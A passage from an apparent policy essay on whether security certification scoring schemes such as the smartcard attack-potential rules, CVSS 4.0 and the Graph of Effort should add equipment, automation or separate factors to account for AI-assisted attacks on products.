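No certifier appears to have proposed scoring AI mainly under equipment, but the existing rules count software as equipment. O'Donoghue lists tools as a separate item for software attacks and notes that they differ from hardware equipment. The first question in the Graph of Effort is whether ready-made AI tools exist, which is close to asking how easily attackers can get the equipment.

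One objection is that evaluators could count the same work twice. For example, if attackers spend two months building scaffolding for an agent, evaluators might add points for those months as elapsed time and again for the scaffolding as bespoke equipment. The smartcard rules already prevent this for analysis software, and certifiers could apply the same rule to scaffolding.

A more basic objection is that evaluators classify equipment mainly by price and availability, which are poor indicators of what an AI model can do. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were on general sale at similar prices, they would probably get the same equipment score, despite their opposite results on the Zero Energy network. Evaluators would still need to re-estimate time and expertise to account for the difference. If they added points for the AI without re-estimating those factors, a product would seem harder to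 attack because its attackers had better tools.

### Adding a factor for scale or automation

CVSS 4.0 and the Graph of Effort record automation separately from the main severity score. Rodriguez and colleagues also want to measure how easily AI can repeat a task across many targets. O'Donoghue calls the scaling of attacks catastrophic for connected devices but doesn't propose a factor for it. No certification body appears to have proposed one either.

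A separate factor for automation could help buyers who own thousands of identical devices, but the smartcard rules already cover much of automation's effect in the exploitation score. If automation lets a layman repeat an attack in less than an hour, the scores for time and expertise fall, so lowering the total again for automation would count the same advantage twice.

Scale also depends on how many attacks people choose to make. The Golden Gate Institute argues that an advance in AI will significantly increase attacks only if it helps with every step that currently limits their number, the increase doesn't provoke a response that holds attackers back, such as retaliation, and the advance doesn't help defenders equally. In some phishing attacks, for example, attackers may run out of suitable victims. Knowing that attackers can automate one step, or even a whole attack, therefore isn't enough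 to predict how many attacks will follow.

### Giving up the single total

Some researchers prefer separate measures to a total, as Schröder and Breier did for their attack on a neural network. Rodriguez and colleagues break down the resources an attack requires by stage, because defenders need to know where AI reduces them. Neither group addresses product certification, and no certifier appears to have called for abandoning the total.

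There is a good argument for separate measures when attackers use AI. Two attacks can have the same total even if one is difficult because of the programming and the other because of the laboratory work. A better AI model might make the first much easier and barely affect the second, but nobody could tell from the totals which product was more exposed.

The objection to using separate measures is that EU certification bodies have to decide whether an attack takes more or less effort than a certificate covers, and separate measures don't settle that. If AI reduced the time an attack takes but the attacker needed more equipment, evaluators would still have to weigh one against the other. The points tables set that trade-off in advance and in the same way for every product. Without them, each laboratory would decide it case by case, and developers would find it harder to predict or challenge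 the result. Certifiers could keep the total and publish the factor scores beside it, but the scores might also help attackers see which part of the product's protection depends on work that AI now does easily.
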